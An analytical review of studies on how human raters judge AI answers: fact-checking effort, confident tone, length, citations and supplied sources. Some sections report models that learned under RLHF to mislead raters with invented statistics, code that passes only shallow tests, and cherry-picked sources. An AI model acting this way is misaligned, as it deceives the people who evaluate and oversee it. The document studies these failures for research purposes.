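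The time workers spent on each statement was also a poor warning sign. In August they still averaged 140 seconds per statement, which was 14 times the minimum and longer than their pay covered.

Workers' choice of results also changed. In July and August, fewer workers selected the first result, and the August workers often picked the eighth, ninth or tenth. Roitero and colleagues suspect that they scrolled straight to the bottom and clicked. The team had interpreted a spread of choices as effort in the experiment on politicians, but interpreted it as random clicking a year later. Both interpretations may be right, but we can't tell from a link's rank alone, without looking at the page. In the experiment on politicians, 3–4% of links led to Quizlet, a flashcard site. Some of those pages may have been useful notes on American politics, but the flashcard link in the COVID-19 task is a reason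 to doubt it.

Roitero and colleagues attribute the decline in the work to the workers rather than the age of the statements, because returning workers didn't get worse in the same way. In August, returning workers spent 213 seconds per statement, compared with 140 for newcomers, and across the four runs they were usually at least as accurate. Each run also excluded everyone who had taken part before, so the supply of careful workers may have been running low, though Mechanical Turk is large and 100 people a month is not many.

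*In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano's thesis bringing these experiments together, describes the long-running work as showing improvement over time. The returning workers' results fit that description, but newcomers got worse from May to August. Even the returning workers may not have improved much. Roitero and colleagues credit experience, but people who accepted a second invitation to the same fiddly task, for the same pay plus a one-cent bonus, were probably more conscientious already.

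A company that requires a link for every claim in an AI answer could run into the same problem. The requirement gave the researchers a way to spot empty work, but someone had to open the links. Anyone who opened the Wikipedia page on "truthfulness" could see that it was irrelevant.

### The people who left

The figures on queries and time per statement describe workers who finished the task, and most people who started it did not finish. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* reports that about 9% of workers completed the task in May, 87% abandoned it and 4% failed the quality checks too many times. The 2021 paper reports different shares for the same run, with 30% finishing, 56% abandoning and 14% failing. The later figures are probably better, because their counts add up to the stated total of 334 workers, unlike the earlier ones, and because they resemble those from the other experiments, where between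 25% and 35% finished.

By either account, most of those who quit did so before judging any statements, so searching can't have worn them down. They may have disliked the questions about politics, found the puzzles annoying or seen how much work was coming.

In the 2021 figures, 219 people judged at least one statement. Of these, 100 finished, 73 gave up and 46 failed. Workers received the code they needed for payment only after completing the task successfully, so someone who searched carefully for seven statements and then stopped earned nothing. *In Crowd Veritas* recommends partial payments for studies that run over several sessions, which would also make sense here. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, many people left right after their first full attempt failed the checks, and some tried up to eight times before giving up.

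In the May run, the workers who finished were probably the more diligent ones, so the logs probably exaggerate how hard ordinary workers search. But in August, 36% of workers finished, a larger share than in May, and much of what they submitted was worthless. Finishing takes persistence but not necessarily diligence, since a worker can click through the form.

An ordinary preference task also selects people differently. Someone who would have left this experiment because links were compulsory might still be willing to choose between two AI answers, and their choices would go into the training data. The experiment's logs don't show how such people work.

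### When searching makes a false story more convincing

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories. This contradicts the assumption behind the discussion so far, that searching at least moves people towards the truth.

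In the first study, researchers showed about 3,000 Americans popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. They encouraged half of the participants to search online before judging whether an article was true. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict counted as correct. Encouragement to search raised the chance that someone believed a false or misleading article by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%, a relative increase of 19%.

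In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points. Among people who had correctly called an article false at first, 17.6% switched to "true" after being prompted to search, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, so some of that change may not be due to searching. The first experiment avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and it found an effect of similar size. However, the increase it found on a seven-point scale of belief was not statistically significant.

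Belief still rose by 6.6 points when Aslett and colleagues gave the same articles to new participants three to six months later. With popular articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, when reporters everywhere were covering the pandemic, the increase was 6.7 points. These results suggest that belief didn't rise simply because the stories were too new to have been debunked or too obscure to attract good reporting.

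The fifth experiment is the closest to paid rating, since its 1,677 participants came from Mechanical Turk. Those in the search group had to use Google, and a browser plug-in recorded the top ten results they saw and the pages they visited. Searching raised belief mainly among people whose results included low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which search engines have little reliable material. Unreliable sites copy one another's stories, including distinctive phrases, so someone who types one of those phrases into Google gets several pages that agree with the original article and takes them for independent confirmation.

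This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to search or not, but they did not randomly assign the quality of the search results. People who see poor results may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to believe a false story, including the search terms they choose. The plug-in data also covered only 73% of the search group's judgements of false articles.

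Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so it didn't simply make them worse at judging news. Pages that repeat a story tend to make it more believable, whether or not the story is true.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after searching. These viewers were sceptical before they searched, which may have led them to look for rebuttals. Aslett and colleagues found the opposite effect with articles about COVID-19, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

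Neither experiment used AI answers, and the risk probably depends on the kind of error. If a model invents 1911 as the year a ferry service began, no network of websites will be repeating it, so a search will turn up either the right year or nothing useful. A false story that the model learned from the web is riskier to check, because the pages it came from may still be online. A rater who pastes the model's sentence into a search engine, as workers in the COVID-19 experiment sometimes did with viral statements, is then quite likely to find those pages.

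## Ratings of confident and polished answers that contain errors

The workers in the misinformation experiments had to search, because the form asked for a link. Most people who rate AI answers can finish the task without searching, so tone, length or a neat argument can more easily sway them. Three research teams tested this by comparing raters' verdicts with errors that the researchers had planted or could identify independently. Raters in all three experiments accepted many wrong answers, but for different reasons, and in one experiment they had checked the answers and still misjudged them.

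### What a confident tone hides

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo paid crowd workers on Prolific to judge summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Their first study covered 900 texts, most from four AI models and the rest written by people. One group of raters saw two texts at a time and answered ten yes-or-no questions about each. They judged whether the text was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or badly formatted, whether it refused a reasonable request or acted as if it were a person, and whether it misrepresented the request, contradicted itself or got facts wrong. A separate group scored the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

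The error raters' instructions, in the appendix, asked them to use Wikipedia or Google to check whether any facts were inaccurate. The instructions for the overall scores didn't mention searching. Hosking and colleagues didn't log searches in either group.

The second study covered 1,500 AI answers and tested the effect of tone. The researchers gave the models instructions that raters could not see. Some called for cautious answers, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and some for authoritative and persuasive ones. Others called for short, simple words or for long, technical ones. One model's cautious answer to a question about how to make sloe gin included a disclaimer that the model didn't know much about it, and described ordinary gin instead. The same model's authoritative answer began "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

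Changing an answer's tone might also change how many errors it contains, so the researchers annotated 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
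| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Raters reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, even though the researchers found more. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. These figures assume that raters were right every time they reported an error, so the true ones are probably lower. Some raters may have marked a cautious answer as wrong simply because it sounded unsure.

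The researchers' percentages are based on few answers. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. The raters' figures seem to come from a larger set, because some are too small to come from 60 answers. At these sample sizes, the difference between the cautious and authoritative gaps is probably real, but the smaller difference between the ordinary and authoritative gaps could easily be due to chance.

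Raters trusted answers that sounded confident, but there is no sign that they trusted complex language in the same way. They marked about the same share of answers as wrong whether the language was simple or complex, and the gap was smaller for complex answers.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality (1 would be a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused which, since a good answer may also sound more confident.

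### Why attentive raters missed facts

The attention check is evidence against carelessness as the explanation for the missed errors. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one answer with an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. This shows that most raters were reading the answers, but not whether they looked up facts, because they could pass the check just by noticing that an answer was off topic.

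Raters were more likely to mark the swapped answers as factually wrong, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Under those instructions, a correct recipe should still be rated correct when it is paired with the wrong question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements, which would also explain why confident answers seemed more accurate.

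Raters' pay is a better clue to how much they searched than the errors they missed. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on a prompt, two answers and a full list of questions about each answer. A how-to guide can easily contain ten claims. Workers in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* took 85 seconds per statement. At that rate, a rater had time to look up only one or two claims in a pair, so most claims in the longer answers must have gone unchecked. The pay figures don't show how many raters used Google at all.

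Combining the verdicts also hid some errors that raters noticed. Each text in the first study received four verdicts, and Hosking and colleagues kept the most common one. A rater who looked up a fact and found it wrong could be outvoted by three who didn't.

The agreement scores suggest that the vote often overruled raters who had marked a text as wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, raters scored 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong. By the standard formula for this scale, a score of 0.64 is only possible if individual raters marked at least about 14% of texts as wrong, but the combined verdicts marked about 6%. If the texts used to measure agreement were typical, more than half of the raters' error marks, correct or not, were outvoted. The second study used a similar procedure, so its table probably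 understates what individual raters noticed. A company that collects one rating per comparison would keep all of these marks, including the mistaken ones.

Hosking and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts a text's overall score from its errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. Refusals may well annoy users more than factual errors do, but many raters presumably didn't know about the factual errors. The error labels were also unreliable, which makes any kind of error look less important in such a model than it is.

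Raters who were asked about errors also gave each text an overall score, and these scores followed the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the list. Evidently, some raters can take accuracy into account but don't think to do so until asked.

### Three major errors or fifty fewer words

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately included errors in the answers, so there is much less doubt about which ones were wrong. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some had false facts, some had spelling or grammar mistakes, and each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

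On Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the answers. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, compared 200 pairs. They qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English more than in the subjects of the questions. Neither group's instructions mentioned searching, and the researchers did not record any searching.

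The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one version is rated $D$ points above another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
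| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct but with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated a correct answer 121 points lower when its length was halved and 66 points lower when several major errors were added. Based on each group's ratings, crowd workers would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, and the graduates would do so only 31% of the time.

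Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers did not check facts, while experts could, though imperfectly. The planted errors suggest a different explanation. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day, watching Netflix for at least five hours and taking up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Readers can doubt this advice without looking anything up. A worker who preferred it to a sensible answer had either not read it closely or cared more about something else, such as the amount of detail, and a search would not have helped in either case.

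The graduates' results fit the same pattern. They rejected answers with major errors, but a single minor error lowered an answer's score by only 25 points, which means the graduates would prefer the correct version just 54% of the time. Most minor errors were invented names or wrong numbers. An answer about stress mentioned meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen", and a rater would have to search for the name to suspect that it was invented. The graduates took about two minutes to read and judge each pair. They seem to have caught the errors that a careful reader could see but missed many that needed a search.

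Wu and Aji tested whether crowd workers noticed errors but valued length more, by asking them to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, a short correct answer scored 963 and a short answer with several major errors scored 955. A preference for detail can't explain why the scores were so close, because both answers were short and the question was about accuracy.

Random clicking could partly explain why the crowd's ratings stayed close to 1,000, the starting value, since random clicks pull every rating towards it. Workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, which is too short to read two 100-word answers at an ordinary pace. But they weren't all clicking at random, because the long version beat the short one by at least 72 points in every category. People can judge length at a glance, so a hurried worker can prefer the longer answer without reading either.

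The paper's summary is only partly right that answers with factual errors did better than short or ungrammatical ones. Crowd workers gave answers with several major errors nearly the same rating as answers with grammar mistakes (1025 and 1015), while the graduates rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points higher than those with major errors.

### Raters who checked and still approved wrong answers

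The critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* casts doubt on how Wen and colleagues trained their models, but the raters' verdicts on the resulting answers are still useful evidence about how people judge convincing mistakes.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge answers to questions about a long passage. After a practice round, they kept 35 and dropped those who were very inaccurate or agreed blindly with the model. The passage was on the screen, and the instructions did not mention the web. The raters used their full three minutes and earned twice as much for a correct verdict.

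Raters accepted 70.2% of wrong answers from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI answers, up from 46.7% before that training. Every question had two possible answers, so raters who ignored the model's argument and guessed would have accepted about half of the wrong ones.

The model's arguments often included invented evidence. One question asked about moving research funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The model supported its wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations. A rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". This rater may have looked for the figures in the passage and run out of time, or may never have looked. Wen and colleagues recorded how long raters took but not what they read.

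In a smaller test, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the correct answer. The model was right more often but had no incentive to argue well, and raters tended to say they were unsure. Much of their confidence evidently came from how well an answer was argued.

The programming experiment gives better evidence about checking because Wen and colleagues recorded it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. Testing a program is roughly like searching for evidence about a factual claim, since both provide evidence beyond how convincing the answer looks. The researchers disabled copying so that students couldn't paste the program into ChatGPT.

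When the students checked programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. But they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. An untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the students usually caught programs like the untrained model's on their first test.

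This result is partly due to how Wen and colleagues trained the model. In a pilot, the students had mostly written simple tests, so the researchers imitated human judgement by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass the sort of test that a student would write. Ordinary training on preference ratings may have a weaker effect. The students' behaviour still shows that raters can check every program, take their time and accept nearly half of the wrong ones. In terms of the detection-rate formula, they had a high checking rate but a low chance of catching an error once they checked.

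### Could the raters have been right?

| Raters | Outside evidence | Time | Record of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, errors | Told to use Wikipedia or Google | Median under 2 min 46 s for two answers | None |
| Hosking and colleagues, overall scores | Not mentioned | Median under 1 min 23 s for two answers | None |
| Wu and Aji, crowd workers | Not mentioned | At least 20 s for two answers | None |
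| Wu and Aji, graduates | Not mentioned | About 2 min for two answers | None |
| Wen and colleagues, passages | Passage supplied, web not mentioned | 3 min for one answer | Time only |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Students could run tests | About 9 min for one program | Time and tests |

In most of these experiments, a missed error is a disagreement between a rater and a researcher, and sometimes both judgments are defensible. One of the sloe gin recipes described sloes as "prune plums". Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, a wild relative of the plum. A strict rater who looked this up would call the description a factual error, while another might read the same page and decide it was close enough for a recipe. The second rater's verdict would look the same as that of someone who hadn't searched.

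Cautious answers make this harder. If a model writes that sloes might be a kind of cherry but that it isn't sure, raters could reasonably disagree about whether the answer is factually incorrect, because it makes no firm claim. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting AI falsehoods, count a false claim stated as fact as a hallucination, and a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an ordinary error. Under this rule, even a rater who has checked everything should treat confident mistakes as more serious than hesitant ones, whereas Hosking's raters were more likely to let confident mistakes pass.

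The two annotators for that competition agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models, on another scale where 1 is perfect. They had a clear rule, verified answers and supporting evidence, so at least some of the disagreement in other studies probably comes from raters who relied on different evidence, or none.

The researchers' verdicts can be wrong too. Hosking and colleagues admit that theirs are not strictly unbiased, since they annotated the answers themselves and knew what they were testing. They say they worked carefully but don't say whether they searched for evidence. Still, about 13 of the 14 errors they found would have to be false alarms to bring the error rate for authoritative answers down to the raters' 2.2%, which is hard to believe. Such mistakes also can't explain Wu and Aji's results, because Wu and Aji planted the errors deliberately.

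Annotators who provide the reference verdicts often miss errors too. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled factually consistent. They judged each possible error suggested by an AI model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, though they sometimes couldn't decide whether a suggestion was an error.

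*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem in four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful to their sources. Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of these summaries contained a sentence that all five AI judges marked as unfaithful. A manual review of a sample confirmed that some of the human labels were wrong. The review covered only summaries that people had passed, so it couldn't have found faithful summaries that people had wrongly labelled unfaithful. If Hosking and colleagues also overlooked errors, their raters missed more than the table shows.

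### Length and formatting in 2026

These experiments used answers from older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. More recent evidence on style comes mainly from arenas, where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. Arena voters may not be paid raters, and their votes do not measure accuracy.

Raters tend to choose the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), it won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Wu and Aji's crowd ratings imply that a correct 100-word answer would beat a correct 50-word one about 67% of the time. In *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text were more strongly associated with winning than length was when all three were analyzed together.

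*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes cast on 116 models at Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked with winning. Neither makes a claim more likely to be true, although a model that writes well may also know more. An earlier paper on the site, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that longer and more confident answers may win even when their information is no better, and that some users may not read both answers carefully.

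Reward models can exaggerate these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers, for example by making them longer or adding jargon, and compared people's choices with those of four reward models. The reward models favoured the altered answers more than people did. So a developer who trains on ratings from people who slightly favour polish may end up with a model that favours it more strongly.

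The closest recent evidence on missed factual errors comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbot answers to medical questions. The first annotators frequently missed errors that medical experts or fact-checkers later confirmed. Cecil and Freedman point out that the errors in long answers can be subtle and surrounded by correct text, which makes them much harder to spot. An AI judge helped by suggesting further errors for people to review, but it also missed some that the annotators had caught.

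## Raters who are handed the source

Most of the raters in those experiments would have had to find evidence themselves, and few had the time. Some tasks remove this step by supplying a quotation, a link or a whole encyclopedia. The rater then only has to read it and decide whether it supports the answer.

### Quotations instead of research

Shortly before InstructGPT, OpenAI built a rating task that gave raters the sources behind each answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages from the pages it opened, and write an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words count as swear words. Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its passages, and had a seven-step procedure to follow.

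1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its passages.
3. Rate how trustworthy the sources are.
4. Mark how well the sources support each claim and whether the claim is relevant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Choose the better answer overall.

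OpenAI's raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers, while Hosking's error raters typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters didn't lose money by reading slowly. It also told them to give more weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information than to whether it addressed the question, and to treat the former as the most important criterion. The raters who later produced InstructGPT's training data had to put helpfulness first.

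OpenAI did not require raters to do their own research, because Nakano and colleagues thought this would be difficult and subjective. Claims can be technical or vague, and even with a search engine a rater often needs expertise to judge them. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is much easier. Clear rules for that decision are also easier to write, which should make raters agree more often.

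The agreement figures show little sign of this benefit. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, the same figure OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's raters, who had no passages to read. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differed and the WebGPT team counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement. The raters' final choice also depended on support, usefulness and coherence, and people can disagree about the last two even after reading the same passages.

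Raters could also skip most of the procedure, because for most of the project OpenAI required every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, a rater could ignore the passages and simply pick an answer. The average time of 10 minutes per comparison suggests that many raters did more than that. Even if a full comparison took half an hour, the others would still have averaged almost eight minutes, since (10 − 0.1 × 30) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 7.8. That is long enough to read the passages, but it doesn't prove that anyone did. Five people also supplied about half of the project's data, so the habits of a few raters mattered a great deal.

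### What a well-chosen quotation can hide

WebGPT's raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. Like Google's rule for LaMDA, this exemption can let a popular myth pass without a source.

Passages also don't help raters when the source is wrong, as with the outdated leaflet from the Harrow Point ferry. Raters had to judge how trustworthy each source was, but a ferry company's own leaflet looks like a good source for its fares. WebGPT sometimes quoted much worse sources. For example, when asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

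Training can make this worse. In the strongest version of WebGPT, the model produced 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one that raters would probably like best. The model could visit different websites on each attempt, so the reward model was choosing among sources as well as wordings. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick passages that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the overall evidence. A rater who reads only the chosen passages can't see what the model left out.

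They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle made-up details, so they did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, although they believed it did.

OpenAI did use open search in one test, which compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit. The researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers, hired new raters, and warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications. They asked the raters to use a search engine for any claims "that aren't obvious to you", which left the raters to decide when to search.

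### About a minute per sentence

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, required raters to read the sources. The researchers tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four search engines that write an answer and cite web pages for it. Applicants on Mechanical Turk had to read the guidelines and judge five practice answers, and each received personal feedback. The 34 people in the main study judged each answer in three steps.

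The raters first scored how fluent and how helpful the answer was. Next, they decided whether the cited pages fully supported each sentence that made a claim about the outside world. Finally, they judged whether each citation gave its sentence full support, partial support or none. If a citation gave any support, they had to paste in the supporting sentences from the page.

Liu and colleagues required a source even for common knowledge, such as the statement that the Pope is Catholic. Under this rule, a rater who already believes that coughing stops heart attacks still has to look for the claim on the cited page. If the page repeats the myth, the rater should mark the sentence as supported, because the task measured whether sources backed the answer, not whether it was true.

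Raters spent about four minutes on an answer with at least one citation. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of these answers as 65 words. AI-written sentences in FActScore's own study averaged 15 to 20 words, so a typical answer probably had three or four sentences, which works out at roughly 60 to 75 seconds each.

Liu and colleagues paid raters $1.00 to judge an answer with citations and $0.38 for one without, aiming for $15 an hour. At that rate, the payments cover 4 minutes and 1.5 minutes. Some of the time went on scoring fluency and helpfulness, but the difference suggests that raters needed about 2.5 minutes per answer for the cited pages, or around 40 seconds per sentence. If a quarter of the sentences had no citation, the figure would be closer to 55 seconds per cited sentence.

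Min and colleagues counted more than four claims per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT. If the search engines' sentences contained as many, raters had about ten seconds of reading time per claim, though biographies probably contain more facts than most answers.

Ten seconds may be enough to check a sentence that the search engine copied almost word for word from the page, as these engines often did. It is too short to read a long article and confirm that something isn't there.

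The pasted sentences are better evidence of checking than a bare link, since a rater has to open the page to copy from it. But raters only pasted text when they judged that a citation supported its sentence, so a rater in a hurry could save time by marking it as giving no support. Raters probably didn't do this much, because they judged that 74.5% of citations did support their sentences.

Liu and colleagues had three raters each judge the same 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement. Agreement on WebGPT's overall preferences was lower, at 73%, which fits Nakano's argument that people find it easier to agree about whether a source supports a claim. Only one rater judged each of the remaining answers.

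The first step of the task also shows how little a helpfulness score reveals about the sources.

| | Sentences fully supported by citations | Citations that support their sentence | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat received the highest score for helpfulness, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Raters gave this score before they judged the citations, so it resembles an ordinary preference rating. Training a model on these scores alone would have rewarded it for answering like YouChat.

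But the scores don't prove that unsupported claims fooled the raters. Liu and colleagues suspect that Bing Chat scored lowest because it copied accurate but irrelevant text. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it answered with material about biological evolution. A rater who had read every source would find that unhelpful too. The study also covered only four search engines, and their helpfulness scores were close together.

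### Wikipedia as the source

Min and colleagues gave raters a much larger source, English Wikipedia. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI write short biographies of 183 people, and split each biography into single claims, usually 25 to 40. Raters compared every claim with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims included background details that no longer mattered because an earlier claim was unsupported.

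These raters were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test. They earned $15–25 an hour, and each biography cost $4, which pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. Biographies averaged 34 claims, so raters spent about 17 to 28 seconds on each claim. The real time may be shorter, since the $4 may also have covered splitting the text into claims. Raters could work this fast partly because they judged three biographies of the same person together and had to familiarize themselves with that person's Wikipedia page only once.

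Two raters judged the same biography in 10% of cases. They agreed on 96% of claims by InstructGPT, 90% of those by ChatGPT and 88% of those by PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI is larger after accounting for chance. Two people assigning labels at random, in the same proportions as the real raters, would have agreed on about 39% of InstructGPT's claims and 55% of PerplexityAI's, which is higher because most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported. PerplexityAI's errors were also subtler. For instance, it wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was his league's Pitcher of the Year, when Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week.

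The researchers then examined the disagreements and decided for themselves what had caused each one.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | 21% | Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor": Wikipedia's title for him agrees, but he sold metal detectors that others had invented first |
| Likely, but not stated | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since" joined the England team: he is in it, but the page is unclear about when he joined |
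| How strict to be | 11% | A building was Edmonton's first with a green certificate: the page calls it the city's first "project" to get one |
| Subjective claim | 21% | The actor Chadwick Boseman was a "pioneer" |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | An ambassador started in 2008 or 2009 |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Rater's mistake | 21% | Leach is a left-handed batsman: the England team's page has this |

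About 70% of the disagreements (the first four rows) were debatable, and more careful reading would not have settled them. Only a fifth were plain mistakes. Raters disagreed on about 9% of claims, so their disagreements revealed mistakes in roughly 2% of claims. The true rate of mistakes is presumably higher, because two raters who make the same mistake don't disagree.

A second sample supports this. Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that raters had labelled "not supported" and concluded that three of the labels were wrong. One of the three claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's own.

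Raters misjudged the claim about Leach's batting in the same way. They had all of Wikipedia available, but in these cases they apparently read only the person's own page. Raters who are given an encyclopedia still have to do some searching. These mistakes led raters to reject true claims, whereas the mistakes they make with polished prose lead them to accept false ones.

Rejecting a claim properly can take more reading than accepting it. A rater can accept a true claim after reading one sentence that confirms it. But for seven of the 30 claims, the only evidence against what PerplexityAI said was that it appeared nowhere on Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A rater can check this quickly by searching both pages for a name. It takes longer to confirm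 that a page never mentions an actor's gifts to charity, because an article could describe them in many ways.

Even a rater who reads the whole source can only be as accurate as the source. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched for them elsewhere on the web. Three were true, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. A rater given only Wikipedia would count all 30 as errors, but could have found that those three were true by searching the web.

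### Citations that people don't open

All these raters had instructions to judge an answer against its sources, though WebGPT's raters could often skip the details. Someone who sees an answer with citations but has no such instructions may treat the presence of citations as a sign of quality. That would be a poor guide, since Min and colleagues report that PerplexityAI's citations had little correlation with its factual precision.

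Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people looked at the citations in AI answers. About 300 participants from Prolific each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and the web address appeared when a participant moved the mouse over a number. For some participants, the addresses were unrelated to the answer because the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions.

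Participants looked at a link's address for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 looked at least once, and those 83 did so for an average of 2.3 answers out of ten. Anyone using a mouse has to move it over a link before clicking, so participants probably opened a page for even fewer answers.

People were more likely to look at least once if they had five citations (58%) than if they had one (25%). Five citations may have made them more curious, but people were also more likely to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident.

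We can't estimate from these figures how often raters told to check would open a source. Ding and colleagues asked about trust, not accuracy, and paid everyone $2 for a task that took about 17 minutes, so checking earned participants nothing extra. Participants also chose their own questions and may have known some of the answers. Their behaviour is a better guide to preference tasks in which the answers have links and the instructions don't mention them.

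Citations still raised average trust scores, from 7.73 for answers with none to 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. Since people looked at an address for fewer than one in ten of the cited answers, most of this increase must have come from the bracketed numbers rather than the pages they linked to. The increase is small, and the analysis makes it look more certain than it is by treating each person's ten ratings as independent.

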